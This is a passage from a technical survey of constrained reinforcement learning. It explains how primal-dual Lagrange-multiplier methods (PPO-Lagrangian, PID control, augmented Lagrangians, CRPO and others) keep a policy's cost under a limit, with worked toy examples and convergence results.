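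where α is a step size and the bracket keeps the price between zero and a chosen maximum. The price rises while the policy is over its limit and falls while it is under. Zhang and colleagues borrow this rule from primal-dual methods, and *CSPO* (2026), a later paper on constrained policy optimisation, describes FOCOPS as a primal-dual update in the space of policies. The practical algorithm thus shares its derivation with CPO but not CPO's way of setting the price. CPO calculates a new price from each batch, so a sudden violation changes the next step at once. In FOCOPS the price carries over and moves gradually, so it can still be too low for several updates after the cost has jumped.

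## Primal-dual updates and the Lagrange multiplier

The Lagrange multiplier in a primal-dual method changes gradually, so it lags behind the cost. It tends to be too low while the cost is rising and too high while the cost is falling, so the policy can oscillate around the limit. Most later variants add a term to the multiplier that responds immediately to the current cost.

### Two alternating updates

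The *Lagrangian* of a CMDP with one cost is

$$L(\pi,\nu)=J(\pi)-\nu\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \nu\ge 0.$$

A primal-dual method looks for the policy that maximises L and the multiplier ν that minimises it. It alternates between two gradient steps, with step sizes η and α:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\big[J(\pi_\theta)-\nu J_C(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \nu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \nu+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_\theta)-d)\big).$$

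The policy is the *primal* variable and the multiplier ν is the *dual* variable. The limit d does not appear in the policy update, so it affects the policy only through ν.

At the solution, ν equals the return gained per extra unit of permitted cost. For the robot at the single fork, which turns left with probability p, the return is 4 + 4p and the cost return is 10 + 30p, so ν is 4/30, or about 0.133. If ν is lower, always turning left maximizes the Lagrangian, and if it is higher, always turning right does. At exactly 4/30, every value of p gives the same Lagrangian. So no fixed ν is enough to make the robot turn left with probability 1/2, which is the solution to the constrained problem.

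PPO-Lagrangian replaces the plain policy step with PPO. *CSPO* gives pseudocode that reduces to PPO-Lagrangian when the paper's own correction is switched off. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their costs. Suppose the coin-tossing robot records an average of 28 hazard steps in its batch.
2. Estimate a reward advantage and a cost advantage for every action taken, using a separate learned value function for each.
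3. Combine the two into A − νA_C. With ν = 0.1, turning left scores 2 − 0.1 × 15 = 0.5, so this update makes left turns more likely.
4. Take a series of gradient steps on PPO's clipped objective, stopping early if the KL divergence from the old policy passes a threshold.
5. Update the multiplier from the average in the first step. With α = 0.005 and a limit of 25, ν rises from 0.1 to 0.115.

In this iteration the policy moved further into violation of the constraint because the Lagrange multiplier was still below 0.133. The multiplier's update came after the policy's and was too small to raise it to that value.

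CPO would react faster than PPO-Lagrangian because it calculates its multiplier afresh at each update. In the two-parameter example of the previous section, CPO's multiplier was 0.74. If the next batch put the policy 0.1 above the limit, that multiplier would jump to 1.58 at once, while PPO-Lagrangian would raise its multiplier by only α times 0.1. However, CPO calculates the multiplier from estimated gradients, so a single noisy batch can distort it. PPO-Lagrangian averages such noise over many batches, which is also why it reacts slowly.

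### Why the cost oscillates

The single fork is enough to produce a full cycle. Suppose each policy update adds 0.05 times the slope of the Lagrangian, 4 − 30ν, to p and keeps p between 0 and 1. The multiplier ν has a step size of 0.005. The robot starts by always turning right, with ν = 0.

| Update | Cost return (limit 25) | Multiplier | Next policy step favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.0 | 0 | left |
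| 3 | 28.0 | 0 | left |
| 5 | 39.3 | 0.060 | left |
| 7 | 40.0 | 0.207 | right |
| 9 | 30.0 | 0.340 | right |
| 10 | 20.7 | 0.365 | right |
| 12 | 10.0 | 0.270 | right |
| 14 | 10.0 | 0.120 | left |
| 16 | 14.5 | 0 | left |
| 18 | 26.5 | 0 | left |

The cost first exceeds the limit at update 3, but the multiplier does not pass 0.133 until update 7, when the robot is already turning left every time. The multiplier peaks at update 10, after the cost has fallen below the limit. It stays above 0.133 until update 14, and until then the robot takes the long way round and earns a reward of 4, when it could earn 6 within the limit. At update 18 the cost is over the limit again. Over the 15 updates of the cycle, the average cost return is under 24, but the violation regret is 73.

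*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains this lag with control theory. Apart from the floor at zero, the multiplier is α times the running sum of past violations, a scheme engineers call *integral control*. The sum grows as long as the violation lasts, so it peaks when the violation ends, a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaks. Stooke and colleagues observed the same lag while training a simulated four-legged robot.

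Their analysis, which builds on work by Platt and Barr from 1988, shows what determines whether the swings die out. Let x be the policy parameters, f the negative of the return, and e = J_C − d the excess cost. If both variables move continuously, then ẋ = −∇f − ν∇e and ν̇ = αe. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot{x}+A\,\dot{x}+\alpha\,e\,\nabla e=0,\qquad A=\nabla^2 f+\nu\,\nabla^2 e.$$

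This equation has the same form as the one for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back to the limit, and A acts as friction. At the fork, return and cost are both linear in p, so their second derivatives are zero and there is no friction.

Raising α makes the multiplier change faster. On a task where the four-legged robot must press buttons, Stooke and colleagues found that a step size of 0.1 removed the cost oscillations but also reduced the return, because the multiplier jumped between extremes and the policy was often learning only to reduce cost. Convergence proofs usually require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, but Stooke and colleagues point out that this can allow many infeasible policies before the penalty takes full effect.

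### Reacting to the current violation

Stooke and colleagues replace the running sum with a *proportional-integral-derivative* (PID) controller, a standard device in engineering:

$$\nu=\big[K_P\,e_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,(J_{C,k}-J_{C,k-1})_+\big]_+,\qquad I_k=(I_{k-1}+e_k)_+.$$

Here k counts updates, and the user chooses the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D. The integral term is the multiplier from the ordinary method, so setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers that method. The proportional term responds to the current violation and disappears when the violation does. It adds friction to the spring equation. The derivative term responds when the cost is rising, even if it is still below the limit.

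Their algorithm also calculates the multiplier before the policy step, so each step uses the latest cost. At the fork, this reordering alone lowers the violation regret per cycle from 73 to 53, but the cycle continues. Adding a proportional gain of 0.01 to the integral gain of 0.005 limits the peak cost to 32.6 and the total violation to about 30, after which the cost settles close to 25. A derivative gain of 0.02 would act even earlier. When the cost return has just risen from 16 to 22, the derivative term adds 0.12 to the multiplier and the proportional term subtracts 0.03, so the multiplier is already 0.09 before any violation.

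Stooke and colleagues tested the controller on four Safety Gym tasks with robots ranging from a simple point to a twelve-jointed quadruped. They summarized the results with the undiscounted form of violation regret, averaged over four runs per setting. Proportional control lowered this regret on all four tasks for every integral gain below 0.1. On a difficult quadruped task, it also achieved combinations of high return and low violation that integral control alone could not reach at any gain. The derivative term removed the overshoot on the button task.

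The controller was introduced with two changes to the policy update. Dividing the combined objective by 1 + ν stops the policy step from growing with the multiplier ν. Multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length gives reward and cost equal influence at ν = 1, so the same controller gains work when the rewards are rescaled. With this scaling, learning curves on the point robot's task were nearly identical for rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10.

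Other groups have had less success with PID. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between a PID multiplier and an ordinary one on TRPO, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a car drives to a goal, the mean cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without it, but the 99th percentile was higher with PID, at 83 compared with 64. Results in *CSPO* were also mixed. PID raised the return of a hopping robot from 607 to 1,579 at a similar cost, but on the point robot's goal task its return was 6.4, compared with 21.8 for PPO-Lagrangian. PID can damp oscillations, but its three gains need tuning, and if they are poorly chosen it can perform worse than an ordinary multiplier.

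### Adding a penalty for exceeding the limit

An *augmented Lagrangian* puts the immediate reaction in the policy's objective instead of the multiplier's update. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, use

$$L_\beta(\pi,\nu)=J(\pi)-\nu\,e(\pi)-\frac{\beta}{2}\,[e(\pi)]_+^2.$$

The gradient of the last term is β[e]₊ times the cost gradient, so the total weight on the cost gradient is ν + β[e]₊. At update 4 of the cycle above, the cost return is 34 and the multiplier is only 0.015. A β of 0.01 raises the total weight to 0.105. Methods that use a penalty without a multiplier may need a very large β to enforce the limit, which makes optimisation unstable. Here the multiplier provides the weight needed in the long run, so β can be moderate.

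The one-sided penalty does not help when the multiplier falls too late. At update 11 the cost return is 10.3 and the multiplier is still 0.344, but the penalty is zero because the policy is feasible. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a two-sided version with an effective multiplier of max(0, ν + βe). With β = 0.01, the effective multiplier at update 11 would be 0.197.

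The difference also affects the theory. Ding and colleagues claim that for a large enough β and a multiplier near its optimal value, any feasible policy at which the gradient of L_β is zero is a local solution of the constrained problem. The fork is a counterexample. At ν = 2/15 the one-sided objective is flat for every p up to 1/2, so a robot that turns left a quarter of the time meets the condition, but its return is 5 when a feasible policy could get 6. Its policy would not change until the multiplier fell. The two-sided penalty reduces the weight on cost when the cost is below the limit, so the only maximum is at p = 1/2.

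Ding and colleagues also add a term to the multiplier's update:

$$\nu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \nu+\alpha\,e_k+k_d\,(J_{C,k}-J_{C,k-1})\big).$$

They describe the new term as momentum or derivative control. But over many updates, the changes in cost add up to the current cost minus the initial cost, so the new term is the same as the proportional term of Stooke and colleagues, except when the multiplier hits its floor of zero. It differs from Stooke and colleagues' derivative term, which does not accumulate.

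In simulation, the version with this term earned 33.7 on a robot-arm task, compared with 18.7 for PPO-Lagrangian and 33.8 for an earlier augmented Lagrangian method. All three met the velocity limits. On a walking quadruped with three limits, the gain over PPO-Lagrangian was only 2%, measured with a single random seed. When Ding and colleagues reran their method on this task with five seeds, two of the five runs met all three limits without exception, compared with one run for the version without the term.

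It is unclear how much of this is due to the penalty. Ding and colleagues set β equal to the multiplier's small learning rate, although their theorem requires a large value, and multiplying it by 50 or 100 led to violations. The update as printed also omits the current violation from the squared term, which would then discourage any increase in cost, even when the cost is well below the limit.

They also trained a simulated robot arm to fit a gear onto a shaft, then ran the learned policy on hardware without further training. It succeeded in 80% of 20 trials, compared with 30% for ordinary PPO. The mean peak contact force in successful trials fell from 53 to 29 newtons, and to 22 with the added multiplier term. The hardware test included no other constrained method, so it is stronger evidence for using a force constraint than for this way of enforcing it.

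### Allowing for the steepness of the constraint

The policy change needed to correct a constraint violation depends on how sharply the cost return responds to the parameters. Suppose the cost return is 10 above its limit. If its gradient has length 5, the nearest feasible point is about 2 units away in parameter space. If the gradient has length 50, the nearest feasible point is only about 0.2 units away, and a 2-unit step would overshoot it.

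*CSPO* uses this distance, e/‖∇e‖, to scale the penalty. Its effective price is

$$\nu+\kappa\,\frac{[e]_+}{\|\nabla e\|^2+\epsilon},$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero and κ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation to remove. In the shallow case the addition is 0.4κ, and in the steep case it is 0.004κ. Like the penalty in PPO-EAL, it vanishes once the policy is feasible, so it speeds up the return to safety but leaves an inflated ν in place afterwards.

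Over nine tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds each, *CSPO* reports a typical final cost within the limit on every task. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on four, by 0.5 to 5.5. On the point robot's goal task, PPO-Lagrangian earned 21.8, an earlier augmented Lagrangian method with a plain quadratic penalty earned 23.1, and CSPO earned 23.8, all within the limit. More than half the improvement therefore came with the quadratic penalty, and the confidence intervals of CSPO and the augmented method overlap. Scaling by steepness may matter more on the hopping robot, where CSPO earned 1,692 and the augmented method 1,230.

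Recovery was often slower where the constraint was steep. For a simulated humanoid, CSPO took an average of 6.2 training epochs to become feasible again from steep regions and 2.3 from flat ones. The paper presents the slower recovery as deliberate caution, and the policy kept almost all its reward in both cases. The experiments used κ = 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation, so some of the advantage may come from choosing κ by type of task. The paper also proposes setting κ to the violation divided by the limit, capped at 1, which needs no tuning. Costs that are rare or change abruptly remain difficult because their gradients are noisy.

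### Charging for cost before the limit

Except for the PID derivative term, these corrections start only after a violation. Yang, Wang and colleagues propose a penalty that takes effect earlier in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*. A classical penalty of this kind is the *logarithmic barrier*, which adds (1/t)·log(d − J_C) to the return, where the constant t sets how sharply the barrier rises near the limit d. The resulting multiplier is 1/(t(d − J_C)), which grows without bound as J_C approaches d.

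The robot at the fork would never reach its limit under such a barrier. With t = 1, the barrier's penalty per unit of cost equals 0.133 when the cost return is 7.5 below the limit, so the robot settles at 17.5 and earns 5 instead of 6. With t = 10, it settles at 24.25 and loses only 0.1 of return, but the barrier rises so steeply that one update can take the policy past the limit, where the logarithm is undefined. Stooke and colleagues note that barrier methods therefore typically assume policies that are already feasible, which causes trouble with random starting policies and noisy cost estimates. In the experiments in *CSPO*, a barrier version of PPO finished above the limit on eight of the nine tasks. A penalty that acts before the limit is reached therefore still needs a rule for updates that exceed it.

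### Smaller policy steps at higher prices

A rising multiplier ν changes the policy's optimisation problem as well as its solution. If the gradients of return and cost change by at most L_R and L_C per unit of parameter distance, the gradient of the Lagrangian can change by up to L_R + νL_C per unit. A learning rate that works when ν is small may therefore be too large when ν is large.

Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this by training a simulated car with the multiplier held fixed. At ν = 1 a learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003, and at ν = 5 the order was reversed. They derived two rules from upper bounds on the error that each policy update leaves. One bound is smallest at a learning rate of 1/(2(L_R + νL_C)), and the other at μ/(2(L_R + νL_C)²), where μ measures how strongly the Lagrangian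 curves. The derivation assumes a strongly convex problem, which reinforcement learning rarely provides, and the constants are hard to estimate. The practical versions are

$$\eta=\frac{H_1}{\nu+H_2}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \eta=\frac{H_1'}{(\nu+H_2')^2}.$$

With their settings of H₁ = 0.001 and H₂ = 3, the learning rate falls from 0.00033 at ν = 0 to 0.000125 at ν = 5. This is similar to dividing the objective by 1 + ν. But PPO usually runs with the Adam optimiser, which largely cancels any rescaling of the gradient, so changing the learning rate has a more direct effect.

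On four simulated tasks, Chen and colleagues' adaptive learning-rate rules beat every constant rate they tried on two and matched the best on the other two. All the runs used a PID multiplier, so these gains are in addition to any from PID. The main benefit was less dependence on tuning. When they multiplied the learning-rate constants by factors from 0.2 to 4 on the car task, the average return was 514 for constant rates and about 530 for both adaptive rules, and returns varied less than half as much between settings with the adaptive rules. Safety did not improve. With a cost limit of 10, the average cost was 9.0 for constant rates, 9.9 for the quadratic rule and 11.0 for the linear rule.

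### Underestimated costs in off-policy learning

PPO is an *on-policy* method, meaning it discards its data after each update. An *off-policy* method stores and reuses old experience, so it needs far fewer new steps and has fewer chances to do harm. But it has to estimate the current policy's cost from data that earlier policies collected, and Wu and colleagues show that this estimate is biased low, which makes the policy look safer than it is.

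Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 20, and the estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 15 or 25. If a policy picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate will be 15 three times out of four and will average 17.5, although the true cost is always 20. Each estimate is also used to train the estimates for earlier states, so the error can build up.

A similar error in the reward estimate often does little damage, because the policy can still rank the actions correctly. The multiplier update, however, compares the cost estimate with an absolute limit. If the true cost is 28, the limit is 25 and the estimate is 22, the multiplier falls when it should rise. Tuning the PID gains cannot fix this, because the controller's input is wrong.

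Wu and colleagues' method, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains several cost networks from different starting weights and uses

$$\hat Q_C^{\,\mathrm{UCB}}=\text{mean}+k\cdot\text{standard deviation}$$

of their predictions, where Q_C is the expected future cost after an action. Where the networks disagree, the estimate is higher. This correction alone could make the policy permanently overcautious, so CAL combines it with the two-sided penalty described above. The penalty steadies the policy, new data then come from a narrower set of situations, the networks agree more closely, and the safety margin shrinks.

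They tested this on a navigation task and a hopping robot, with six seeds each. An ordinary Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, a common off-policy algorithm, severely underestimated cost and violated the limit. The cautious estimate corrected most of this. CAL with k = 0.5 had fewer violations and smaller swings during training than the cautious estimate alone with k = 2, so much of its stability must come from the penalty. But all the networks learn from the same data, and if they share an error, their estimates will agree and the standard deviation will add no protection.

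### How good is the best fixed multiplier?

All these rules are meant to move the multiplier towards a good value. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured how much a good value achieves by itself, using eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Four are navigation tasks with a point robot, and four reward running while penalising speed above a threshold. For each task they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds and 35 million steps per run. They scaled the gradients as Stooke and colleagues do, so that a given multiplier has roughly the same effect on every task.

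Plotting final return against final cost gives an estimate of the *Pareto frontier*, the highest return available at each cost. The multiplier represents the slope of this frontier, which is the extra return from permitting one more unit of cost. The slope varied a lot, even within a task. When the point robot had to drive in circles, return rose steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then barely changed. On the button task, the frontier was nearly straight. For the hopping robot, it was steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

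That last shape cannot be the true frontier. An agent could choose randomly between two policies before each episode and, by adjusting the probabilities, reach any point on the straight line between their average results, so the true frontier never becomes steeper as cost increases. PPO must therefore have missed better policies at intermediate costs, and the measured curves may be well below what is possible.

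Spoor and colleagues then chose the best fixed multiplier for each of two cost limits per task and compared it with two automatic rules, the ordinary gradient update and a PID update. The limits were 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for running. Over the 16 combinations of task and limit, the results were:

| Multiplier | Average final cost within the limit | Highest return among those within the limit |
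|---|---|---|
| Best fixed value | 9 of 16 | 2 |
| Gradient update | 12 of 16 | 7 |
| PID update | 9 of 16 | 6 |

In the remaining case, the point robot's goal task with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit. Which update ranked best depended on the limit. At a limit of 10, the gradient update was best on three of the four navigation tasks. At 25, it was best on none, and the PID update was best on three. When the gradient update exceeded the limit, it did so by at most 11%. The PID update sometimes exceeded it by more, for example with a cost of 27.5 against a limit of 10 on the goal task.

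The fixed multiplier did surprisingly badly for a value chosen using the results of 25 trained settings. On the circle task it produced a cost of 4.75 when the limit was 25, and on the running quadruped a cost of 506 when the limit was 400. Spoor and colleagues attribute small deviations from the frontier to smoothing in their curves. The fork suggests another reason. Where the frontier is nearly straight, a small error in the multiplier moves the best policy from one end of the line to the other. A fixed multiplier cannot correct this, but an automatic rule can, even if it never finds the ideal multiplier, because it keeps comparing the cost with the limit.

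The study is weaker evidence about PID. It tested only one configuration, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term. When the two gains are equal, the proportional term adds only as much to the multiplier as one more integral update would, so it provides little damping. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, which were mostly many times their integral gains. Spoor and colleagues describe their setting as the most common in practice and acknowledge that other gains might behave differently. The comparison therefore shows what users may get from a common configuration, but not how a well-tuned controller would perform.

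Results also varied widely between seeds. On the running cheetah with a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier had an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so an average below the limit is weak evidence that the next run will stay below it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. If final costs are normally distributed around the training limit, half of all runs will exceed it. Setting the training limit one standard deviation below the required limit would reduce the share of runs that exceed the required limit to about one in six, but it would also lower the return by an amount that depends on the slope of the frontier.

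## What is proved about violations in primal-dual training

The standard convergence theorems for primal-dual methods bound the average violation over all updates. The policy's cost can swing above and below the limit indefinitely during training and still satisfy such a bound. Since 2023, several papers have proved stronger bounds, either on the violation of the latest policy or on the violation regret. Most of these apply to problems small enough to store separate action probabilities for every state, and their assumptions exclude most neural network policies.

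### The dual problem

For each multiplier ν, let D(ν) be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies:

$$D(\nu)=\max_\pi\ \big[J(\pi)-\nu\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big].$$

The Lagrangian of a feasible policy is at least its return, because J_C(π) − d is zero or negative. D(ν) is therefore never below the best feasible return, which is called *weak duality*. The *dual problem* is to find the ν that minimizes this upper bound. The *duality gap* is the difference between that minimum and the best feasible return, and *strong duality* means that the gap is zero.

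For the robot at the single fork with a limit of 25, the best feasible return is 6. The dual function D(ν) is 8 at ν = 0, 6.5 at 0.1, 6 at 2/15 and 7 at 0.2. Its minimum equals the best feasible return, so the duality gap is zero.

The dual problem has only one unknown per constraint, and the dual function D is convex in the multipliers ν even when the original problem is hard. The multiplier update of a primal-dual method is an approximate gradient step on D, because it uses the cost of the current policy, while the exact gradient requires the cost of the policy that maximises the Lagrangian.

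### Why a CMDP has no duality gap

Strong duality usually follows from convexity, but a CMDP is not convex in the policy. For example, the robot with two forks turns left at the first with probability p and takes the 40-step shortcut at the second with probability q, so its expected cost is 40pq. The cost is zero if it always turns left and then takes the detour (p = 1, q = 0), and also if it always turns right but would take the shortcut at the second fork (p = 0, q = 1). Both policies are feasible under a cost limit of 5, but averaging them at each fork gives p = q = 1/2 and an expected cost of 10, which is infeasible.

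Averaging visits instead of action probabilities avoids this problem. The *occupancy measure* ρ(s,a) of a policy is the discounted fraction of time it spends in state s taking action a. If the robot tosses a coin before each episode to choose between the two policies, it reaches the second fork in half its episodes and always takes the detour there. A single policy with p = 1/2 and q = 0 has the same occupancy measure and also has zero constraint cost.

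In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove that the duality gap is zero if a strictly feasible policy exists. The average of two occupancy measures is always the occupancy measure of some policy, and return and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different cost limits therefore gives a policy with the average return and the average cost, so the best return is a concave function of the limit. Together with strict feasibility, this concavity implies a zero gap.

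The strong duality argument needs fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which returns and costs are evaluated under the worst case in a range of transition probabilities. The duality gap in this example is positive, and it becomes zero when the range shrinks to a single value. Proofs based on strong duality also fail when rewards vary between episodes, according to *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026).

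As the previous section showed, even the optimal multiplier does not single out the right policy at the fork. Constrained learning is therefore not just ordinary learning plus a search for the right multiplier, although *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) infers that it is from the zero-gap theorem. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) warns against treating a CMDP as an ordinary problem with a fixed multiplier, even the optimal one, an error known as the "scalarization fallacy".

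### The role of a strictly feasible policy

*Slater's condition* requires some policy π̄ whose cost return is at least ξ below the limit, where ξ is positive. It keeps the optimal multiplier ν\* finite:

$$\nu^*\ \le\ \frac{J(\pi^*)-J(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

At the fork, always turning right keeps the cost 15 units below the limit and gives up 2 units of return, so the bound is 2/15, which equals the optimal multiplier. If the owner lowers the limit to 10, always turning right is the only feasible policy, and its cost equals the limit. Every multiplier of at least 2/15 then solves the dual problem. In training, the multiplier can only rise, because no policy has a cost below 10.

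The algorithms in the next few theorems often cap the multiplier at a multiple of 1/ξ, so the user must know ξ or a lower bound on it. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods*, consider this a mild requirement because designers usually know some strictly feasible policy. This assumption is reasonable for a robot that can avoid all cost by standing still, but it is harder to check when every useful behaviour has some cost.

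### Natural policy gradient primal-dual

The *natural policy gradient* multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the matrix H from the CPO update, so that the step depends on changes in behaviour. Ding and colleagues combined it with the usual multiplier update in 2020 and extended the analysis in the 2022 paper. When the policy has a separate parameter for every state and action, their update is

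$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\big(A^{\pi_k}(s,a)-\nu_k A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big)\Big).$$

This has the same form as the ideal policy in FOCOPS. Each such update improves J − ν_k J_C, but it may lower the return or raise the cost.

Suppose rewards and costs per step lie between 0 and 1, the advantages are exact, and Slater's condition holds. Over T updates, with a multiplier step size proportional to 1/√T, Ding and colleagues prove that

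$$\Big[\frac1T\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)\Big]_+\ \le\ \frac{2/\xi+4\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T},$$

and that the average return is within 7/((1−γ)²√T) of the best feasible return. The bounds do not depend on the number of states or actions. For the ordinary gradient, they could prove only a rate of 1/T^{1/4}, with a factor that grows with the number of states and actions and a restriction on the starting policy.

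The method reaches the global optimum even though the problem is not convex. The bound is of little use for predicting training time. With γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1, the largest possible cost return is 100, and the bound guarantees an average violation below 1 only after 3.6 billion updates. If the algorithm has to estimate advantages from sampled episodes, the number of episodes required for an accuracy of ε grows as 1/ε⁴, so making ε ten times smaller requires 10,000 times as many episodes.

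### Switching between reward and cost

Constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO; Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses no multiplier. Before every update, it estimates the return for each cost. If every estimate is within its limit plus a small tolerance, the algorithm takes a step to raise reward. Otherwise it takes a step to lower the cost for any one of the violated constraints. After training, it picks its output at random from the policies that passed the check.

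Under CRPO, with the previous section's policy step size and a tolerance of 0.5, the robot's cost at the fork goes from 10 to 16, 22 and 28, then back to 10. Violation regret grows by 3 every four updates, compared with 73 every 15 updates for the ordinary multiplier. CRPO reacts immediately, but it overcorrects at this step size because cost at the fork changes much faster than reward. The average return is 5.2, although 6 is possible.

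For finite problems, Xu and colleagues prove that the output's expected shortfall in return and expected violation both shrink as 1/√T. The bounds grow with the square root of the number of states times the number of actions, and they do not cover policies that failed the check. At the fork, the output has a cost of 10, 16 or 22. The bounds leave out the policy with a cost of 28, although the robot used it in training.

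Xu and colleagues contrasted CRPO's violation rate with the 1/T^{1/4} rate then known for primal-dual methods with function approximation. Ding and colleagues have since improved the primal-dual rate to 1/√T, apart from approximation errors, so CRPO no longer has that theoretical advantage. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on two simple control tasks, with ten seeds each, CRPO kept costs almost exactly at their limits, while costs under a primal-dual method with a tuned step size drifted above and below the limits.

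### Zero average violation from unsafe policies

A bound on the average violation permits the alternating pattern described in the first section. If the cost return alternates between 45 and 5 under a limit of 25, the average violation is zero after every pair of updates, but the violation regret grows by an average of 10 per update. The multiplier has no net change either, because it rises by 20α after one update and falls by 20α after the next. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that if violation regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so does the signed sum of violations, but the reverse does not hold.

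A bound on the average does bound the expected cost of the *mixture policy*, which picks one of the past policies at random before each episode. In the example, that expected cost is 25. But the user would have to store every policy from training, and half the episodes would still use the policy whose cost is 45. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu and Lin, 2026) calls such mixtures impractical.

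Ding and colleagues prove that training with a slightly stricter limit can reduce the average violation to zero, but this alone does not prevent individual updates from exceeding the original limit. For example, if the original limit is 25 and the training limit is 24, the costs could alternate between 44 and 4. The average cost would then be 24, but the violation regret would still be 9.5 per update, because every other update exceeds the original limit by 19.

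### Making the latest policy converge

*Last-iterate convergence* means that the return of the current policy approaches the best feasible return and its violation approaches zero. Ding and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, prove it for two primal-dual methods that update the policy and the multiplier together with equal step sizes. One adds *regularisation* to the Lagrangian:

$$L_\tau(\pi,\nu)=L(\pi,\nu)+\tau\Big(\mathcal H(\pi)+\tfrac12\nu^2\Big).$$

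The entropy H(π) is larger for more random policies, and τ sets the strength of both terms. Entropy makes the objective strictly concave in the occupancy measure, and the squared multiplier makes it strongly convex in ν, so there is a single solution. At the fork, entropy supplies the friction that the ordinary method lacks. The multiplier update becomes

$$\nu\leftarrow(1-\alpha\tau)\,\nu+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi)-d),$$

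before any cap or floor. The multiplier now decays a little at each update, so it can hold steady only if the cost stays above the limit by τν. Regularisation therefore replaces a large oscillation with a small permanent violation.

The other method uses an *optimistic gradient*, which treats the latest change in the gradient as a forecast of the next one. Without caps or floors, this amounts to replacing the current gradient g_k with 2g_k − g_{k−1}. For the multiplier, the replacement adds α times the latest change in cost. This term is similar to the one in PPO-EAL and acts as proportional control with a gain of α. The method makes the same replacement in the policy gradient.

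With the step sizes of the previous section, a linear approximation around the solution at the fork gives the following:

| Update | Size of a small oscillation after each update | Cost return once settled (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | grows by 11% | does not settle |
| Regularised, τ = 2 | shrinks by 10% | 25.3 |
| Optimistic | shrinks by 19% | 25.0 |

The proof for the regularised method uses a single measure of distance to the regularised solution that combines the KL divergence between policies with the squared error in the multiplier. In the version that Müller and colleagues extended to several constraints, each update multiplies this distance by 1 − ητ, where η is the step size and τ is the regularisation strength, apart from an error term that depends on η. If η and τ are both 0.01, halving the distance takes about 7,000 updates. With a larger τ, the method converges faster,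 but to a policy further from the true solution.

For the original problem, the regularised method converges sublinearly, so each further gain in accuracy takes more updates than the last. The optimistic method converges linearly, so the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per update, but that factor depends on the problem and may be very close to 1. The main results for both methods assume exact value functions. With a suitable safety margin, either method can also produce a final policy that satisfies all the constraints.

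### Bounding violations while exploring

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities has to learn them by acting, and a bound on violation regret must include the violations that occur during this exploration. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound of order √K over K episodes, up to logarithmic factors, so four times as many episodes would roughly halve the bound on the average violation per episode. The algorithm uses an augmented Lagrangian and updates only the multiplier by gradient steps, and it requires a lot of computation.

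In the 2024 paper, Müller and colleagues gave the first efficient primal-dual algorithm with sublinear violation regret. It combines the regularised updates with optimistic exploration, which is unrelated to the optimistic gradient. The algorithm builds a model of the environment from its data and assumes that rarely tried actions are better than estimated. For a cost constraint, it assumes that their costs are lower than estimated, the opposite of CAL's cautious estimate. Some early violations are therefore likely, and the theorem bounds their total.

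The regularisation has to weaken as the planned number of episodes grows. With τ fixed at 2, the permanent violation of about 0.26 per episode at the fork would add up to about 260 over 1,000 episodes and keep growing linearly. In small simulations, Müller and colleagues found sublinear violation regret for their algorithm but not for unregularised ones.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) addresses the same difficulty with a safety margin that shrinks during training, and with step sizes and regularisation that can vary over time. With this method, violation regret hardly grows with the number of episodes. At the fork, a margin of about 0.26 would be enough to offset the permanent violation, and a smaller margin would be enough as τ fell.

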